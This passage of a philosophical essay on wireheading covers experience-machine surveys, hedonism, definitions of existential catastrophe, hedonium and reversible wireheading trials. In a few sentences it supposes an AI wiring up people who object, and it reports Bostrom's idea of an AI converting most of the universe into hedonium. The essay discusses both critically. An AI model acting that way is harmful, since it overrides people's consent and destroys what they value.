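De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he thinks people value the life they are used to, even if it is entirely virtual. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, far more of his students should have wanted to leave. But his groups were small, and if 54% of a group of 24 want to leave, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. He also never asked his students Nozick's original question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that only 13% of those already inside chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison group alone.

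Weijers's figures show how much of the refusal status quo bias might explain. Acceptance was about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris case than for Nozick's offer. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing distractions. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found the same mistake among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the lay people.

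Some of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be attachment to other people. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that De Brigard's students would have had to give up everyone they knew to disconnect. Weijers's later survey supports him, since acceptance was 26 points higher when family and friends had already gone in. In that group, people who described their relationships as supportive were more likely to go in. This is probably the most important result for a wireheaded civilization, where everyone would enter together. But wireheads would meet nobody, while the respondents expected to meet improved copies of their families inside.

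In the survey of 140 people, those who had felt depressed during the past week were also more willing to enter. Weijers tested many traits at once without correcting for it, so this result could be due to chance.

### What the bias leaves unexplained

Even in the Boris case, 45% of the students chose a less enjoyable real life. Weijers concludes that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which welfare depends only on mental states. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that the scenario is even weaker as a defence of hedonism. People who chose the machine for Boris may value reality but value pleasure more. That would also explain why De Brigard's students were so much more willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for prison.

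To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose the real life, and seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no option for "equally good", the answer a hedonist should give. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

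Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, identifies a deeper fault that he calls the Freebie Problem. If two lives are equally pleasant, even someone 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real one, because they give up no pleasure and there is a 1% chance that it is better. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be tiny. The Boris case suggests that many give it enough weight to outweigh a large loss of pleasure.

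None of these surveys covered wireheading in the strict sense. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that experience machines offer far more than pleasure, since their users can still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. Inglis instead described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure and no virtual world, and only about 5% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

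That is the most direct evidence there is, and it is strikingly negative. But it doesn't settle how well the inhabitants would be living, because respondents could think the inhabitants would feel wonderful and still regret the loss of art or of humanity's other projects. Respondents were also judging the life in advance, and Smart's point was that a life can repel people who would be contented once they were living it. People seem to object more to having nothing but artificial pleasure than to the pleasure being artificial, since 53% accepted Hindriks and Douven's pill, which leaves the rest of life in place.

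De Brigard (2025) maintains his earlier view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* and adds that people may refuse the experience machine because they dislike risk. He also points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. Their example gives some support to simulated lives but little to plain bliss, because they value what they do and whom they meet.

### Wanting more than happiness

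In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills to replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be much more fun than doing the science, and Yudkowsky said that for that reason he would make sure never to take them.

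Yudkowsky accepts that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that this makes happiness their only reason. If he takes a painkiller while writing, he may care about other results besides having less pain. All value would reduce to happiness only if no other result counted in any decision anyone made. He also thinks that someone who valued everything for the happiness it brought them could care about other people only as a source of warm feelings.

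He concedes that a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room would have no value if nobody ever saw them. Everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. This fits multiplying the scores better than adding them, because experience can be necessary for value without being all of it. A wirehead's life, like the unseen pictures, is missing a part, because it has experience but no discovery.

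As a claim about what people want, this is convincing. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* adds some evidence from rats. The first time they were short of salt, their brains showed signs of wanting an intensely salty solution that had never given them any pleasure. But hedonism about welfare is a different claim, which Crisp defines in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* as the view that pleasure is the only thing good for any being, and that only its pleasantness makes it good. A hedonist can therefore admire Yudkowsky for refusing the pill and still think he would be better off taking it. People knowingly make their own lives worse for things they care about, as when a scientist ruins her health to finish an experiment.

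Hedonists still have to explain why so many people, asked only what was best for Boris, chose reality. Their usual answer is that such intuitions are unreliable. Smart illustrates how one could go wrong. If we had got an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would find cheese disgusting in itself. Similarly, we may recoil from idle pleasures because in ordinary life they lead to illness, poverty and neglected children, and keep recoiling even when a philosopher tells us to assume that they don't.

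Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a similar point about Crisp's comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One person really writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, while the other is in a machine and only seems to do these things. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we prefer the first life because it helps other people, and then mistake this moral judgement for one about what is good for the person living it. In a society where everyone is already blissful, there is nobody left to help, so this reason for preferring the first life would not apply.

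Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, so that even the wish to stay in the real world comes from a search for pleasure. The salt-starved rats are hard to explain on this view, and so are the people who refuse the machine after hearing how pleasant it is, unless those people have unconscious motives that nobody has shown to exist.

Bramble doubts that Nozick's experience machine would be so good even for a hedonist. He argues that its artificial companions couldn't supply the full pleasures of love and friendship. He also thinks that a machine which erased your memory of entering might end your life and start someone else's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats both worries as refusals to accept the thought experiment, because Nozick stipulates that the machine works. But both are fair questions about real stimulation. If a person's memories, plans and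 attachments all fade during stimulation, it is doubtful whether the person who chose it still exists to enjoy it.

The hedonists' replies weaken the case against wireheading without establishing the case for it. If evolution and habit can mislead us about the value of reality, they can also mislead us about the value of pleasure. A hedonist can answer that pleasure is different because we know it is good from feeling it. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* holds that all pleasures have in common that they make us feel better. But this supports only the claim that pleasure is good, not the claim that nothing else is, which a defender of wireheading needs.

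### If the current produces mostly wanting

All these arguments assume that the people in the society are enjoying themselves. Smart said there was no doubt about it because Olds and Milner's rats learned to press the lever, but later research on wanting and liking has shown that lever-pressing is a poor test of pleasure.

Smart also borrowed the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that enjoying yourself means doing what you want to be doing and not wanting to do anything else. By that definition, a rat that ignores its food to press a lever is enjoying itself perfectly, even if the current only makes it want to press again. The definition fails for a device that produces the wish directly, though it works for ordinary activities like golf, where someone who wants to play and has no other wish is usually having a good time.

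A hedonist has to judge such a life by how it feels. If the current produces craving with no pleasure or discomfort, the life is worth nothing, which makes it worse than an ordinary pleasant one. If the craving is unpleasant, the life is bad, but the user's behaviour would not reveal this. Suppose a man presses a button every nine seconds, about as often as B-19 did. Each press gives him one second of pleasure at +5, followed by eight seconds of craving at −1. His average is about −0.33, so he would be better off in dreamless sleep. But if someone takes the button away and the craving continues, his average falls to −1, so he has good reason to protest and demand it back.

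On a desire theory, the same man could be living well, because he wants the next pulse more than anything and gets it several hundred times an hour. A person in steady bliss who wanted nothing would have no satisfied desires. A simple desire theorist could therefore approve of the man's life and see no value in the blissful person's, while a hedonist could conclude the opposite.

Portenoy's patient did badly by all three accounts, since she was anxious, at odds with her own wishes and neglecting her family. A better device might have spared her the anxiety and the conflict, and a hedonist could then call her life good. But it would not have given her back her family or anything to do, so someone who multiplies the goods on a list still could not call it a good life.

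## Whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe

Even if every wirehead had a wonderful life, their civilization could still be an existential catastrophe, because that depends on what humanity could have had instead. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes losing our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization survives in a form with little or no value. A planet of well-tended wireheads would still have humans and at least the remains of a civilization, so the dispute is mostly about whether it would be a dystopia.

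### Where the definitions put it

Bostrom gave the most widely cited definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. He divided the possibilities into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, which means roughly that a civilization can do nearly everything physics allows. A wireheaded civilization could fall into any of them, depending on when it begins and how it ends:

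- Human extinction, if the population raises no children and dies out, as Lem expected.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A society that wired itself up with something like today's electrodes and then gave up research would belong here.
- Flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way. An example would be a society that had every possible technology and used it only for stimulation.
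- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and ruins them later, perhaps by taking to its beds after a million good years.

Whether wireheading is a catastrophe depends largely on what counts as "desirable", so none of this shows that it is one. Someone who thinks nothing is more desirable than bliss could call the same society a success.

The EA Forum's entry on dystopias explains that Ord sorts them by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. A society of wireheads who chose stimulation and are glad of it would be a "desired dystopia". If an AI wired up people who objected, the result would be an enforced dystopia, at least until the stimulation made them want it. If the stimulation produced mostly craving and everyone longed to stop, it could even be a dystopia that nobody wants.

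An existential catastrophe doesn't require anyone to be miserable. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the decision may have locked in a catastrophic outcome. Ord also thinks that freezing the world as it is today would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. The comparison with the child fits wireheading fairly well, except that a contented wirehead would never come to resent the decision, as an uneducated child might.

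"Potential" is harder to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining it as the best future that is still possible. On that definition almost nothing would be a catastrophe, since some tiny chance of recovery always remains. She thinks a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever falling should still count as one. By the same reasoning, so should a wireheaded civilization with a 1% chance of ever recovering, if it is bad enough. If it did recover, Greaves would allow us to call the recovery an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as the original one was bad.

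Potential could instead mean what humanity could expect if it acted as well as possible from now on. Greaves rejects this definition too, because in many catastrophes the problem is that people won't act well. For example, suppose wireheads have locked in their own desires but could still reach the off switch. By this definition they would still have great potential, even though they would never use the switch.

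Greaves prefers to compare the expected value of humanity's future with and without an event. She counts the event as a catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests 90% as the threshold but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

This makes the verdict depend on how well things would have gone otherwise. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the best future we could realistically reach has a value of 100, and the wireheaded civilization has a value of 4. Compared with the best future, it has lost 96% of the value. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill expects a future in which humanity survives to be worth only 5% to 10% of what it might be. If the expected value is 5, wireheading destroys only a fifth of it, which isn't a catastrophe at either threshold. To count as one, the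 wireheaded civilization would have to be worth less than 2.5 at the 50% threshold, or less than 0.5 at the 90% threshold. So the more pessimistic someone is about the ordinary future, the less reason they have to call wireheading a catastrophe.

### One planet against a supercluster

Even hedonists might not welcome a wireheaded civilization whose pleasure is real. Many of them are also total utilitarians, who add up welfare across everyone who ever lives, and one blissful planet would hold very little welfare compared with a civilization spread across many planets.

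Ten billion people living in bliss for a billion years would add up to 10¹⁹ person-years, a few million times as much human life as there has been so far. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10¹³ stars supported ten billion biological humans, 10²³ people would be alive at once. If the stars' energy were used to run simulated minds instead, there could be about 10³⁸.

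| Civilization | People alive at once | Person-years in a billion years | Time needed to match the wireheaded planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheaded Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 1 billion years |
| Supercluster, biological humans | 10²³ | 10³² | 53 minutes |
| Supercluster, simulated minds | 10³⁸ | 10⁴⁷ | 3 trillionths of a second |

More intense bliss on Earth wouldn't close the gap, because it would have to be ten trillion times as intense as the pleasure in even the biological supercluster to match the total there. A total hedonist who thinks humanity had a decent chance of settling the supercluster happily should therefore regard a permanent one-planet paradise as nearly as bad as extinction.

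Some hedonists will take this as a reason to stop adding. They could hold that the value of bliss has a ceiling, for instance

*V* = 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*)

where *n* is the number of blissful person-years and *k* controls how quickly more of them stop mattering. With *k* at 10¹⁹, the wireheaded planet achieves 63% of all possible value. With *k* at 10¹⁸ it achieves more than 99.99%, and there is almost nothing left to lose.

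In *Better Futures*, a series partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives reasons to doubt that a ceiling on value helps the case for a one-planet paradise. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only a little. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so twice as much bliss is still about twice as good. The ceiling helps only if it applies just to the difference humanity makes, and it is hard to see why value should depend on who produced it.

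Such a view also has to account for suffering. If there is a limit to how much value good things can add, but no limit to how much bad things can subtract, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a universe-wide civilization might be less than half as good as possible if it devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things. The wireheaded planet could do rather well by that standard, since one planet is much easier to keep free of suffering than billions of galaxies.

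If pleasure adds up without limit, though, a total hedonist would have to give up a guaranteed billion years of bliss on Earth for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a blissful supercluster, with extinction if the gamble fails, because the expected total of pleasure is ten times larger. Many people will think that anyone who accepts this gamble has made a mistake somewhere.

### Hedonium as a goal

A total hedonist who does accept the arithmetic has little reason to stop at wireheading people. Hedonium would produce more pleasure from the same resources, so the ideal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into it. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce describes self-copying probes that spread it outward at nearly the speed of light, and points out that a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all accessible matter, including humans and other animals.

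He concludes that classical utilitarians may be more dangerous than negative utilitarians, whom people usually worry about because they care only about reducing suffering and might therefore welcome human extinction. Once suffering is gone, a negative utilitarian has nothing left to do, but a classical utilitarian would still want to dismantle everyone who remained.

Pearce thinks this prospect appeals to almost no one because we expect to lose our sense of self in undifferentiated bliss. He replies that hardly anyone complains of losing their sense of identity during an orgasm, or wishes the orgasm were shorter. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because an orgasm ends and people still have their memories and plans afterwards.

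Pearce still favours gradients of bliss, largely for practical reasons. He doubts that uniformly rewarding stimulation is compatible with intelligence or critical thought. He also expects natural selection to work against bliss that isn't about anything, while people with varied moods could go on looking after their part of the universe. A committed hedonist could agree with all of this and still think such people are needed only until the probes are ready.

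Pearce also suggests a compromise in which posthuman minds live on an island of intelligent bliss and everything beyond it becomes utilitronium. He expects most people who dislike utilitronium to be indifferent, as they would be if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. Bostrom had proposed something similar in *Superintelligence*, where he considers an AI that does whatever is morally best and concludes that this means creating hedonium. He would be inclined to keep a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for humans and other animals, and let the AI have the rest.

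The hedonist gives up almost nothing by allowing the preserve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so setting one aside gives up a 20-billionth of the total. A single wireheaded planet in an otherwise empty universe is worse for both sides, because the hedonist gets hardly any pleasure out of it and everyone else loses the living civilization they wanted to protect.

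### Ideals that come apart

Hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists agree about most practical questions today. They all favour curing malaria, for example, because health helps people to feel good, get what they want and make friends. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement depends on our powers being limited. A civilization that could design its own members would have to choose what to design them for. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, which an objective list theorist would consider a nearly total loss. If it chose rich and striving lives instead, a hedonist would think it had wasted most of its resources.

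Forethought compares this to two people who start from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction puts them far apart.

People who agree that only pleasure matters can also diverge, because they would still have to settle which experiences are best and what size and kind of brain produces them most efficiently. Hedonium that one hedonist considers ideal could be nearly worthless to another. Hedonists too have reason to fear a wireheaded civilization, since it would probably lock in whatever device it had. If the best possible bliss is a hundred times better than the pleasure from an electrode, then by its own standard a society that stops at the electrode has lost 99% of the value it could have had on its own planet.

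There is a little evidence that pleasure can be far more intense than it usually is. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But respondents gave these ratings from memory, on a scale nobody can check, and the ratings don't show what a redesigned brain could feel.

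MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors and random scores, the average future is worth only about 0.03. A wireheaded civilization that scored 1 for happiness and 0.1 for the other four would be worth 0.0001, about a 300th of that average. If value works this way, wireheading would be a catastrophe even for someone who expected very little from the future. But the result depends heavily on the 0.1 scores. If the other four factors each scored 0.4, the wireheaded civilization would be worth nearly as much as the average future.

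People who disagree this sharply can sometimes both get much of what they want from the same resources. Forethought suggests that hedonists and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose that, with the same resources, such a being has 80% as much bliss as hedonium and 80% as much wisdom as a being designed only for wisdom. Each side then gets 80% of its ideal, whereas dividing the universe in half would give each only 50%. Wireheading alone would give the hedonists up to 100% and the others nothing.

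These deals work best when one side needs only a limited amount of space, or when both sides like the same beings. They help less when people care what happens everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention environmentalists who might want most of the cosmos kept as a nature preserve. These environmentalists would object to Pearce's converted rock.

### Other verdicts

People whose ethics focus on suffering would find much to like in a wireheaded civilization. If it works, it ends human misery, and people who stay in bed won't spread misery to other planets. It might also stop farming animals, since liquid food doesn't have to contain meat. That would be a large gain, because Forethought counts over 70 billion land animals slaughtered in factory farms each year. But a strict negative utilitarian sees no value in the bliss itself, and would rate the planet no higher than an empty one with equally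 little suffering.

The animals that wouldn't be wireheaded are the main difficulty for this view. Pearce argues that a negative utilitarian shouldn't welcome human extinction, because only humans or their successors could ever phase out suffering in the wild. Like extinction, wireheading everyone would leave wild animals without help, unless the caretaker had orders to help them. MacAskill thinks that, given moral uncertainty, we should give suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, a billion animals at −9 points would cancel out ten billion people at +9. Nobody knows how wild animals feel on average, but there are far more than a billion of them. Any AI systems that suffered while looking after the wireheads would count too.

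On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. If nobody settles the supercluster, the people who would have lived there will never exist, so they lose nothing. A hedonist who held this view could therefore welcome the one-planet paradise, as long as it was good for the people who entered it. The same person should be horrified by hedonium, which would destroy existing people to create pleasure whose absence would have been bad for nobody. This reverses the total hedonist's ranking. It also creates a problem for the definition, because Greaves measures badness against extinction and notes that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about extinction. If extinction isn't very bad, an outcome nearly as bad could meet the definition without being very bad.

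Perfectionists, who think the good lies in developing and using human abilities, judge this outcome most harshly. People who never reason, make or attempt anything have almost none of what perfectionists value, so even a billion years of such lives would add little value. A perfectionist might be less alarmed if a minority stayed awake. Eighty million carers with schools and courts could still produce some science and poetry, which might preserve much of what matters to perfectionists who value the highest achievements more than the average level of achievement.

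Even without wireheading, though, people might have little left to achieve. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "solved world" in which technology is mature and people have dealt with their political and social problems as well as anyone can. Machines do all the work better than people. Much of leisure loses its point too, because there is no need to exercise if a drug keeps you fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your brain. If every good future ends up like this, perfectionists can't count all the lost striving against the wireheads, since most of it would have disappeared anyway.

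Bostrom thinks a solved world could still be worth living in, and the first reason he lists is pleasure. He adds experiences with richer content, such as appreciating beauty, and activities done for their own sake. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game, and they would keep some real purposes through their ties to other people and to traditions. For example, a woman might have to keep a promise to her grandmother in person, because having a machine do it wouldn't fulfill it.

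A wireheaded civilization has only pleasure. Its members could probably have kept other goods, such as beauty and games, while giving up little or no pleasure, since a society that can redesign brains could make those goods feel superb. The complaint that they gave these up needlessly is stronger than the usual one about laziness.

### Trying it for a while, or for good

Because so many verdicts conflict, a society considering wireheading should be unsure which is right. That uncertainty is a much stronger reason against a permanent change than against a temporary one.

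If everyone wireheaded for a thousand years and then resumed normal life, they would lose a millionth of a billion-year future. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* distinguishes this kind of loss, which comes from delaying expansion, from the loss when expansion fails or goes wrong. Bostrom compared the two in his 2003 paper. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

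By the same calculation, a small risk of never stopping could make a trial far more harmful. If the thousand years of bliss brought a 1% chance that people would never stop, and permanent bliss was worth almost nothing, the expected loss from that risk would equal the loss from a ten-million-year delay, ten thousand times the loss from the trial itself. The loss stays small only if people really can end the trial. Someone would have to stay out of it, keep the necessary skills alive, and have the authority to switch off the current on a fixed date, whatever the users said at the time.

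A society might not notice when wireheading became irreversible. Greaves imagines a dictatorship whose subjects go on hoping to overthrow it, unaware that its technology has already made it permanent. She thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when the subjects learn the truth. Similarly, a wireheading trial planned to last 1,000 years could become permanent in its thirtieth year, when the last person able to run the hospitals retired.

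Defenders of wireheading can reply that waiting is risky too, because humanity might go extinct while it deliberates. Suppose there is an even chance that permanent bliss is the best possible future, worth 100, and an even chance that it is worth nothing. Locking it in now has an expected value of 50. If a society waits a thousand years and faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving. Waiting is then better only if the society would choose correctly more than about 55% of the time. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, its chance of surviving is only 37%, and waiting is worse even if it were certain to choose correctly.

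This is a serious argument against deliberating forever, but the calculation makes wireheading look better than it is. It assumes that wireheads would face no risks, when they would need protection from the same asteroids and plagues as a society that is still deliberating. It also treats a thousand-year wait as the only alternative, although a society in that much danger could work on reducing the danger first.

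The reply is also stronger on some moral views than on others. Around 60 million people die every year, many of them after a lot of pain, and they would not benefit from a better society in the year 3000. Bostrom accepted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because existing people die during any delay. But a society could offer stimulation to people who are dying or in severe pain without giving it to everyone else, which would keep open the choice of whether the whole society should wirehead. This carries a risk, because the gradual route into wireheading also begins with offering stimulation to these people.

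A deeper doubt about waiting is whether more thought would lead to a better choice. Forethought is pessimistic. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien and decline to act on them, and if there aren't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. So the 55% in the example may be hard to reach.

But a society that waits can divide its resources instead of agreeing on one answer. For instance, people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way while total utilitarians take the other galaxies. MacAskill argues that committing now to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make the major decisions thoughtfully. A society with a great many wireheads could still meet that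 description, but only if enough other people were left to bargain over the rest of its resources.
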